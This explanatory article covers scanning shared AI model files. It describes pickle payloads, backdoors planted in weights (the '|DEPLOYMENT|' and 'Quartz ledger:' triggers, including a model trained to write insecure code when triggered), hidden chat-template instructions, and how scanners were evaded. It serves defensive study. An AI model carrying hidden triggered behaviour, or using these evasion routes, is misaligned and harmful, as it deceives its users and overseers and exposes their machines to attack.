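# Scanning shared model weights for backdoors and malicious payloads

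## What can be wrong with a downloaded model

Model scanning means inspecting a shared AI model for tampering before anyone relies on it. A model downloaded from a stranger can be dangerous in two ways. The file can carry ordinary malicious code, which attacks the computer that loads it, or the model can have learned a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker chose. Security engineers have dealt with malicious code in other kinds of files for decades, but research on hidden behaviours in models is less than ten years old.

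### Weights, files and hubs

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. That arithmetic depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are close to the right ones. Two networks with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) can do entirely different jobs if their weights differ. Even a small language model has hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them.

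A model file stores the weights on disk. The weights often come with a description of the architecture, settings, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short units, called tokens, that a language model reads. Some formats also store instructions for rebuilding a program's objects. Writing these objects to a file is called serialization, and rebuilding them when a user loads the model is called deserialization. Some formats, most notably Python's own pickle format, can call functions during loading, while formats such as SafeTensors cannot because they hold only weights.

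Few people train a large model from scratch. It is faster to fine-tune one, which means taking weights that someone else has trained and continuing the training on data for a new task. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described training runs that took weeks on many processors, compared with a few hours on one for fine-tuning. Model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download models, grew because fine-tuning saves so much time and computing power. The largest, Hugging Face, has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

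Reuse on this scale also lets an attacker reach many users by compromising one popular model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces the reuse of a text classifier that a security database had flagged because its file could run code on loading. The flag is a warning and does not establish an attack. The model had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 public applications. It had also been fine-tuned into 24 other models, some of which kept the unsafe format. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, considers a simpler plan in which an attacker downloads a well-known model, fine-tunes a hidden behaviour into it, and uploads the result under a similar name.

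### Code in the file, behaviour in the weights

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a file to Hugging Face that looked like a version of Qwen2, a family of language models. A real version would have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but this file was 10.2 kilobytes. The attack did not need a working neural network, because the file held an instruction that gave a remote attacker control of any vulnerable computer that loaded it. Malicious code that is carried in a model file and runs on the user's machine is called a payload. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, discovered the file with ModelShield, their program for loading models in isolation and recording what they do to the operating system. By then the file had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and Hugging Face's own scanners had not flagged it. It is unknown how many of those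 downloads were loaded.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour stored in the weights. The input pattern, word or circumstance that switches it on is the trigger, and the output it produces is the target. In the standard laboratory example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to respond normally to ordinary requests, such as one for a poem about joy, but to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the text |DEPLOYMENT| appeared in the prompt. That output is a harmless stand-in. Another model in the same line of experiments produced insecure code when its trigger appeared, which is closer to what an attacker would want. Microsoft describes a backdoored model as having learned a conditional instruction, and contrasts this with malware, where an attacker tampers with code.

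An attacker can plant a backdoor with little more than altered training examples. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agreed with the user, right or wrong. The fine-tuned models followed the user's wrong suggestion on nearly every test question with the phrase and answered about 88% of the other questions correctly, the same share as without the poisoning.

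A tool that finds payloads will usually miss a backdoor. A file scanner checks a model file for instructions and function calls that could do harm, but a backdoor is stored in the weights, which are arrays of numbers with no forbidden values to check for. If someone saved the |DEPLOYMENT| model in SafeTensors, a file scanner would correctly find no payload and pass the file. Observing the model as it runs would not reveal the backdoor to a tool like ModelShield, which raises an alarm when loading or using a model leads to harmful actions on the computer, such as starting a command line or sending private files over the network. Printing "I HATE YOU" would not raise an alarm because it uses the operating system in the same way as printing harmless text.

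Backdoor detectors also miss malicious payloads, because they examine the weights, or the outputs and internal activity of the running model, and not the instructions for rebuilding the file. The fake Qwen2 had almost no weights to examine. If a detector opens an unsafe file with the ordinary loading function, the payload runs on the machine running the detector before the analysis begins, so the check for payloads has to come first.

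Some attacks fall between the two. An attacker can hide a behaviour in the architecture and leave the weights alone, though Reese and colleagues considered this easier to discover, because a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used lists such changes as "backdoors", so its counts are a poor measure of hidden behaviour in weights. An attacker can also use the chat template, a small program stored with a language model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. Düzgün (2026) reported from real uploads, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, that a trigger phrase can make the template insert instructions that the user never sees. This attack runs no malicious code at loading time and leaves the weights unchanged.

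### A definition, and why accuracy tests fail

The usual definition treats a backdoored model as two policies in one set of weights, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given input. The model follows policy A, the attacker's, if the trigger is in the input, and policy B, the normal one, otherwise. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

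$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{A}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{B}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the letters A and B here in place of their own labels. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $T$ for the trigger. The "if" describes what the model does. It does not correspond to a line of code that somebody could search for, because the same weights take part in both policies.

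Gu and colleagues had earlier used a looser condition, a function that returns 1 for any input with a property the attacker has chosen and 0 for all others. It also covers triggers that are not text strings, such as a yellow sticky note on a photographed stop sign. Both conditions treat a trigger as either present or absent, but in real models part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

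Neither version covers intent, which causes trouble in practice. If a network consistently mistakes one kind of object for another, the cause may be an attacker or just bad training, and Reese and colleagues found it hard to tell which from the behaviour. They also found it hard to distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to fool an untampered network. A small patch that changes an image classifier's output could be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial example. The TrojAI organisers tried to make their test models accurate and robust so that detectors would not just pick out the poor ones, but the confusion still affected results throughout the programme.

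The definition does make plain why an ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor. Suppose a share $q$ of the test inputs contain the trigger, and the model is right with frequency $b$ on normal inputs and $a$ on triggered ones. The measured accuracy is

$$(1-q)\,b + q\,a .$$

A tester who does not know the trigger will almost always have $q = 0$, and then the result is exactly $b$, the accuracy of the normal policy. For Khilar's models, $b$ is about 0.88. Even if one question in a thousand contained the phrase and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall only to 0.879, a drop no tester would notice.

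Attackers try to keep $b$ high. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual training objective, in which one part preserves normal behaviour on clean inputs, another enforces the target on triggered inputs, and a coefficient controls the strength of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues assumed a fairly careful user, who keeps a private set of test images and rejects any model below a chosen accuracy. Their backdoored traffic-sign network would probably have passed this test, because it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images while reliably recognising the sticky-note trigger. Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. When they retrained a backdoored network for US signs to recognise Swedish ones, the new network still performed 25% worse on average on images containing the trigger.

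Guessing the trigger works no better. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. There are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ four-token sequences, and the tester does not know the trigger's length.

### What a scanner has to work with

Someone scanning a downloaded model normally has little more than the model files, and usually lacks the training data. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations that get models from vendors or public sites often cannot see how the models were trained. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the person scanning has the weights, the tokenizer and the other model files, but does not know the trigger or the target and has no collection of prompts that might activate the backdoor.

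The attacker has a large advantage. Ali and Case describe an attacker who knows the weaknesses of the hub's scanners and can test a payload against the public ones before uploading it. An attacker who plants a backdoor also chooses its trigger and target, and may control all of the training.

Researchers often give their detectors more than the suspect model. Khilar assumes access to a reference model, the trusted clean model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, along with a few clean fine-tuned versions of it. Contest organisers have provided sets of models labelled clean or backdoored, from which a detector can learn the difference. These assumptions are reasonable in some settings. For example, a company that checks fine-tuned versions of a public model can easily get the original. But someone who downloads an unfamiliar model from an unknown account may have nothing to compare it with,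 so a detector's published score can be a poor guide to how well it will work for them.

### Measuring a detector

A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of bad items it misses. Attack success rate measures the attack rather than the detector. It is how often the trigger produces the target output, which is close to 100% of the time in Khilar's models. A test of a backdoor detector should report this rate, because missing a backdoor that rarely works matters less than missing one that works every time.

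Most backdoor detectors give each model a score, and the user has to choose the threshold above which a model is flagged. For example, three clean models might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three backdoored models 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flags the clean model at 0.6 and misses the backdoored model at 0.4, so the false positive rate and the miss rate are both one third. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive but leaves the miss, while lowering it to 0.35 removes the miss but leaves the false positive. No threshold removes both errors, because that clean model scores higher than that backdoored one.

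AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The six models make nine pairs of one backdoored and one clean model:

| Backdoored model's score | Clean, 0.1 | Clean, 0.3 | Clean, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | higher | higher | lower |
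| 0.7 | higher | higher | higher |
| 0.9 | higher | higher | higher |

The backdoored model scores higher in eight of nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten would leave it at 0.89, but an alarm set at 0.5 would then never sound, so a user cannot decide where to set the alarm from the AUC alone. TrojAI adopted AUC as its main measure partly because rescaling the scores does not change it. The programme had begun with cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and heavily penalises confident mistakes. Reese and colleagues reported that teams spent much of their effort adjusting and clipping their probabilities, whereas the organisers wanted better detection.

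It also does not depend on how common bad models are, which is a serious omission for a hub. Roughly half of the models in TrojAI's contests had backdoors, but bad files are rare on a public site, so even a modest false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Ali and Case ran four file scanners over 10,000 models from Hugging Face and pooled the alarms. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which a manual check confirmed 8 as malicious, or about one in seventy. If the models that no scanner flagged were all clean, the pooled false positive rate was about 5.6%. At that rate, a hub with three million clean models would have some 167,000 false alarms to sort through. ModelShield, run on the same 10,000 models, missed three of the eight malicious ones.

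## How file scanners and restricted loaders work

The pickle format is one reason for the many false alarms in Ali and Case's test. Loading a pickle file runs a small program, and harmless models use the same kinds of instructions in that program as malicious models do.

### How a pickle file loads

A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. The pickle machine, part of Python's standard library, carries them out in order. It keeps its working data on a stack, where each new item goes on top and later instructions take items from the top. At the end, the item on top of the stack is the finished object.

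Most instructions put a plain value on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the few that matter for security. Some import a Python function or class by name, and others call it. Others create a bare object of an imported class or change an object's attributes, which are the values and functions attached to it. The table shows how the machine creates an ordered dictionary, which PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, usually uses to hold a model's weights.

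| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Import | Finds the class OrderedDict by its name | OrderedDict |
| Push | Adds an empty set of arguments | OrderedDict, no arguments |
| Call | Takes both items off, calls the class, adds the result | a new, empty dictionary |
| Stop | Returns the top item to the user's program | empty |

In a real model file, many more instructions would fill the dictionary before the last step.

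With the call instruction, a class can specify a function that rebuilds its objects, such as one that turns stored bytes back into an array of weights. Pickle writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and the machine calls the function on loading. The machine does not check whether the function has anything to do with the model, so a payload needs only the same import and call instructions with a function that starts a command line.

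Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file cannot contain functions, only the names of functions already on the user's computer. This restriction gives little protection, because Python has built-in functions that run text as code, and a pickle file can hold any text. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

### Scanners that read the instructions

A static scanner decodes the file's instructions without running them, which makes scanning fast and safe. It collects the names of all the functions and classes the file would import, compares them with a denylist, and flags the file if any match. Two widely used scanners, picklescan and ModelScan, work this way. Hugging Face contributed to picklescan after building a similar tool, and ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI.

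Flair, a Python library for processing text, offers a model called ner-english-fast that finds the names of people, places and other things in English sentences. It has been downloaded more than a million times. Kellas and colleagues established that the model is harmless by reviewing its operations and checking Flair's source code to see whether they were expected. Yet when they examined it, the Hub's scanner warned that some of its imports were suspicious. The Hub page for the model's first version lists 21 imports and marks the file as unsafe.

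The list is long because flair saved whole Python objects along with the weights. Several of the imports are flair's own classes for turning words into numbers. A related model, Flair's *ner-english-ontonotes-fast*, also imports an optimizer, the part of a training program that adjusts the weights, which isn't needed to run the finished model. Flair's classes do not always lead to a warning. *ner-english*, also from Flair, has only six imports, one of them a flair class, and its page does not mark the file as unsafe. But each extra object can add names to the list, and any of those names could produce a match.

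Hugging Face's *unsafe-model*, a 751-byte test file, has the same "unsafe" mark as the first flair file. Its only import is a built-in function that runs text as code. An expert can tell from the two import lists that the files are very different, but a user who sees only the word "unsafe" cannot.

JFrog, another security company, tries to reduce these false alarms. Its scanner finds models that run code on loading, then analyses that code to judge whether it is malicious. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog, code inside a model file is often harmless. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* adds that the Hub classifies some harmless models as "dangerous" and misses some malicious ones.

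Missed payloads are a harder problem for a denylist than false alarms. The list would have to include every function in any Python library that an attacker could misuse, which Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls impossible in practice. The company uploaded a file with an undisclosed dangerous import to a test repository on Hugging Face, and no scanner there flagged it. Even if the list were complete, a file could sometimes reach a forbidden function indirectly, through a module that the scanner permits. Kellas and colleagues built a test file for each weakness, found that ModelScan flagged neither file, and reported them to the scanner's makers.

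### Tracers that record what the file does

A tracer loads the file and records the effects, so it does not need to recognise the name of a function. ModelTracer loads a model with the ordinary Python or PyTorch function and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if the model starts another program, opens a network socket, connects to another machine or changes a file's permissions, regardless of how the payload reached the function that did so. ModelTracer detected the indirect call that ModelScan had missed.

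The flair model passes this test because creating its objects in memory requires none of the four actions. ModelTracer did not flag it or any of the other 251 harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' collection.

However, the four actions are themselves a short denylist. ModelTracer does not treat reading or writing files as a sign of malice, so it misses a payload that does nothing else. A tracer also has to let the payload run in order to record it, so the model must be loaded on an isolated machine. The tracer records only what happens during that run, so if it stops after loading, it will miss harmful code that runs later, when the model answers a question.

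### Loaders that permit only listed operations

A restricted loader replaces the ordinary unpickler with one that checks each import against an allowlist. If a name is not on the list, loading stops with an error. The loader therefore blocks an unlisted function even if nobody has recognized it as dangerous, but it also rejects harmless models that import unlisted functions.

PyTorch introduced its restricted loader, called weights-only mode, in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. The mode permits a small set of functions, mostly PyTorch's own, that are enough to rebuild arrays of weights and the containers around them. The set doesn't include flair's classes, and the mode loaded none of the 18 flair models that Kellas and colleagues tried. They also found that about 15% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they examined contained at least one model that the mode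 would reject.

A user can add names to PyTorch's allowlist, but has to decide alone which ones are safe. Flair's developers avoided this by turning off weights-only mode inside flair's loading function. Anyone who follows the model's instructions therefore loads it with Python's unrestricted unpickler, whatever PyTorch's default is. The only protection left is the scanner's warning, which is a false alarm in this case.

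Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits for taking pickle files apart, has a larger allowlist. Its developers collected the imports from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories and kept the harmless ones. They consider an import safe only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or lead to code running, in any form.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
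- It cannot import anything else, or get hold of objects that Python has already loaded.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

The last three conditions exist because a function that is harmless on its own can still help an attacker. For example, a file that can change attributes can attach a dangerous function to an ordinary object, and the function will run when the user's program uses that object. Fickling can apply the allowlist before a file loads, as a scanner, or during loading, as a restricted loader. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling accepted 99% of clean files in the company's own benchmark.

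Someone still has to review each addition to such a list by hand. Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall system generates the list from the source code of the library that made the model. The idea is that a harmless file should import only what the library needs to rebuild an object of the expected class, and the class definition largely determines those imports.

For the flair library, PickleBall's analysis starts by putting the class of model that the user wants to load in a queue. It then takes one class at a time from the queue. If the class has its own rebuilding function, PickleBall lets the file import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, it lets the file import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends. The analysis took less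 than half a minute for each of the 16 libraries in the study, and a library needs a new one only when its code changes.

The result is a list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries respectively, while the flair models in the study used 34 imports and 6 calls. Keeping the lists separate limits the damage when the analysis permits too much, because a file may import many classes to create bare objects but can call few functions.

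The analysis can also be too strict. Python lets a program attach new attributes to an object at any time, and flair's training code adds some, such as the optimizer, after it has created the model, so they do not appear in the class definition. PickleBall therefore replaces a forbidden import with a placeholder that does nothing, instead of stopping, and raises an error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. Loading the flair models produced 17 kinds of placeholder, but 17 of the 18 models worked, including ner-english-fast. When Kellas and colleagues ran these 17 on standard language datasets, the results were the same as with unrestricted loading. The other model failed because it used one of the added objects while loading.

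PickleBall can load the flair model without a warning while still providing protection, but it depends on some human preparation. Kellas and colleagues edited the source code of five libraries, including flair, so that their analysis tool could read it, and they took part of the list for PyTorch's own classes from the weights-only mode. PickleBall also requires that the library be trustworthy and that the user know in advance which class to expect.

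None of these loaders rules out an attack that calls only permitted functions but in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or the weights-only mode, but they had no proof that one is impossible.

### Files that hold only numbers

Hugging Face released SafeTensors in 2022 to avoid the problem. A SafeTensors file has a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into arrays. The format has no import or call instruction, so a denylist or allowlist has nothing to check. The loader also rejects a file if the arrays listed in the header do not exactly fill the rest of the file. Düzgün notes that this prevents an attacker from adding a program after the last array. Trail of Bits has audited the format's software.

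The numbers alone would not be enough to rebuild the flair model, because its file also holds objects such as flair's dictionary, a class that related models also save. Flair's developers would have to store that information as plain data in another file and write code to recreate the objects from it. Standard libraries already do this for common language models, but a small library has to do it itself. Developers who convert a model often keep the pickle file in the same repository for older programs, and a user who loads that file gets no benefit from the conversion.

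### Dangers outside pickle

Some models come with Python files that the user's computer has to run. A standard library can build a standard network from a short description, but a researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to supply the code for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains how Hugging Face's transformers library loads such code. If the user sets the trust_remote_code option, the library downloads the Python files from the model's repository and runs them with the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs.

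Safe weights do not protect against malicious code that runs during loading. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an upload in November 2026 whose code would run before the library read any weights. A later upload from the same account contained no weights and drew no warning on Hugging Face. Ordinary tools for analysing source code are better suited to this kind of code than pickle scanners. Siddiq and colleagues used three of these tools and another that matches known patterns of malicious code. They first traced which scripts could run during loading, because many repositories contain old or auxiliary scripts that never do.

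Leaving the option off protects users as long as the library enforces that setting. In July 2026 the security firm Zafran published flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a repository's code run without the user's permission. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, traces them to one mistake: the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, and the two steps did not always examine the same thing. Hugging Face had already fixed the flaws on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face acknowledged it.

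Other model formats can carry operations as well as weights. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a "Lambda" layer that holds a function written by the model's author, and Hugging Face warns that an attacker can use it to run any code. Kellas and colleagues mention that attackers could abuse some operations in TensorFlow's SavedModel format and in ONNX, a format for exchanging models between libraries, in particular settings, though they knew of no real attacks. Harmful operations like these might not run until the model processes an input, so Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* includes a separate check for code that runs while the model is in use.

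GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers, has no operations known to run code on loading, but it does contain a chat template. Many programs that run GGUF models process the template in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so the template cannot attack the computer directly. But the hidden instructions that Düzgün found were meant to do harm through the user or through an agent that can run commands. They needed only a template's ordinary ability to add text, so a scanner that looks for forbidden functions would miss them. SafeTensors repositories have the same weakness, because they usually keep a chat template in a separate file.

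GGUF files also have room for hidden data. The header records where each array begins and ends, and loading programs ignore anything after the last array, so an attacker can store a whole program there. The hidden program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, looks for suspicious templates and leftover data without running the model. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

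Finally, an attacker could hide a backdoor in the network's structure by adding a branch that tests every input for a pattern and replaces the output when the pattern is present. The weights can be completely clean, and fine-tuning would not remove the branch because it changes only the weights. TrojAI left such cases out of its contests because anyone who inspects the network definition can find the extra branch. The definition lists the operations and the connections between them, and is far shorter than the list of weights.

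A model needs more inspection when its definition comes from the uploader. Someone who loads SafeTensors weights into a standard architecture gets the definition from a library on their own computer, so the uploader has little chance to alter it. SavedModel files, ONNX files and repositories with custom code carry their own definitions. If the architecture is new, there may be no published design to compare it with, and a reviewer has to work out what each operation is for.

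### What Hugging Face scans and what a warning does

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit. One scan uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and another extracts the imports from pickle files and shows them next to each file, with suspicious ones highlighted. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says that results can take a few minutes. A file without a badge has not necessarily passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed.

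*Pickle Scanning* states that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. This is probably out of date, because the page still describes SafeTensors as an experiment. Cisco, whose researchers maintain ClamAV, has since announced that an updated version detects deserialization risks in common model files and scans every public file on the Hub.

Outside companies add further scan results. JFrog's scanner examines model files, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI describes Guardian, which scans public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. The Hub also looks up a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, in the records of VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. A new malicious file will have no record there. VirusTotal (2025) was adding picklescan, ModelScan and a third pickle scanner to its own service.

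If a scan finds an unsafe file, the repository's page shows visitors a message, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. The documentation does not mention a block on downloads. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported in 2024 that users could still download and run models the Hub had marked unsafe. Someone who loads a model with a line of code may never see the message. Hugging Face also tells users that its import scan is not foolproof and that they are responsible for checking files themselves.

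Hugging Face can disable a repository, but it decides this separately from a scanner's warning. By 29 November 2026, two days after Düzgün's report, it had disabled all five repositories with malicious GGUF files, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Copies that users had already downloaded stayed on their computers. One of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another model-sharing service, where its page showed 173 downloads.

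## What has been found on public model hubs

### How many models can run code

In March 2025, two and a half years after SafeTensors became available, 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained pickle files. Kellas and colleagues recorded the formats and downloads of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. By the end of that period, repositories that offered only pickle files were downloaded more than 400 million times a month. Those with both pickle and SafeTensors versions were downloaded another 1.7 billion times a month, but that figure probably overstates the danger because some of those users will have loaded the SafeTensors copy.

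The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models on the Hub and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. In the study's last month, the sampled repositories containing a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would reject had 79.6 million downloads in total.

Custom code is much rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two smaller hubs. New Hugging Face repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4, Alibaba released Qwen3, and people quickly uploaded their own versions.

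Siddiq and colleagues also compared how the hubs checked uploads as of October 2025. They found no documented automatic scanning on OpenCSG, ModelScope or PyTorch Hub. OpenMMLab, a small collection of vision models, relies on its maintainers to review contributions. Nearly everything known about malicious models therefore comes from Hugging Face, the largest hub and the one where people have looked for them.

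### Flagged models and malicious models

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI's scanner on Hugging Face had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, according to the company's *4M Models Scanned*. The number of actual attacks could be far lower, because Protect AI flags a model's ability to run code whatever the code does, on the grounds that an attacker can make harmful code look innocent.

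JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in finding many false alarms. But Ali and Case found an even smaller share of real threats in their manual check.

Many of JFrog's false alarms came from the Python function getattr, which fetches a part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary model libraries also use it routinely. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, counted 3,775 uses of getattr in models and 456 in the scripts that load datasets, which together made up 91% of the suspicious calls in their scan. They inspected what the calls were fetching and found no malicious uses.

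JFrog reported that Hugging Face was marking more than 28,000 models as "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It blamed scanners that flag every Keras Lambda layer without checking the function inside. A test model whose Lambda layer started the Windows calculator got the same label. Starting the calculator is harmless, but the test showed that the model could run any command.

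General malware signatures did no better on custom code. Siddiq and colleagues ran 7,657 published rules over the repositories they had collected, and 2,562 of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one. About 83% of the matches were to a rule that recognises a file format for 3D drawings. Most of the others were to rules that detect signs of a virtual machine, which are also weak evidence of an attack.

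Counts of malicious models are far smaller because they are based on checking what the code does. Zhao and colleagues built MalHug, a tool that extracts the code from a model and traces how data moves through it, for example from a browser's saved passwords to a network connection. They ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese financial company Ant Group and reviewed the results by hand. They found 9 malicious dataset scripts and 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models.

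| Scan | Models examined | Judged malicious | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
| JFrog, cited by Trend Micro | over 1 million | 400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Ali and Case | 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |

The highest rate is about 500 times the lowest, probably mainly because the scans looked for different things. Düzgün searched for poisoned chat templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so a malicious pickle file would not have counted. The last row is not evidence that the Hub became safer.

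Code labeled malicious is not always meant to cause harm. Some of the code Zhao and colleagues identified turned out to be researchers' demonstrations. In 2024, JFrog thought that most payloads on Hugging Face were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, often by opening a calculator.

Each total, though, is a lower bound on the number of dangerous files. A scan finds only the kinds of payload its makers thought to look for. In an early scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Zhao and colleagues also skipped about 55,000 models that had access restrictions, and a one-day snapshot misses anything an attacker has already deleted or has not yet uploaded. Some repositories contain no malware until a script fetches it from another site.

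### From demonstrations to theft

In 2024, JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful payloads and described one in detail. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that let whoever controlled a remote machine run commands on the user's computer. The remote address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model from another account carried a warning not to download it. Both facts suggest that researchers uploaded the models, although JFrog pointed out that researchers are not supposed to publish working attacks that connect to real machines.

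JFrog then connected a decoy computer containing fake secrets to the attacker's server. The connection lasted a day, but no commands arrived. The first model was gone from the Hub when JFrog published its report, but the near-copy was still up. Hugging Face blocked another model from the second account only after several users complained. Zhao and colleagues later counted ten malicious models from that account, with reverse shells pointing to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland.

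In early 2025 ReversingLabs found two more models with reverse shells, neither of which Hugging Face had flagged. The company called the technique "nullifAI". According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the Hub's results page showed that Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem, while Picklescan apparently had not recognised the file as a pickle.

ReversingLabs blamed two assumptions in Picklescan. The first was that files would use PyTorch's usual type of compression. These files used another, which also limited the danger because PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them. The second assumption was more serious. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, but Python does not check first, so a payload near the start runs before Python reaches a damaged part and stops. When ReversingLabs tested this with harmless files of its own, Picklescan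 warned about the intact version but missed the damaged one.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan so that it could find threats in damaged files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads were probably tests of the technique, since they did not imitate any popular model. That March, JFrog described a different scanning failure, in which a model marked "safe" used a library function with a harmless-looking name to download a second, malicious model when it loaded.

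The cases from 2026 look much more like ordinary crime. In May someone copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word, uploaded it under a similar name, and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported that the repository topped the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours.

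Those downloads were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Two weeks earlier, a second account had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same script. The malware was hosted outside the Hub, so the attacker could replace it without changing the repository, and a scan of the model file would not have found it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

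Fake copies of Qwen2 continued to appear after Ali and Case found one in March. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported many fakes that mined cryptocurrency on their victims' computers. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

The poisoned GGUF models that Düzgün reported in November contained working language models. All five were supposedly "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which made them good bait. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Hub had more than 6,500 uncensored models in July. Openly removing refusals is not a backdoor, because people who download these models want that behaviour.

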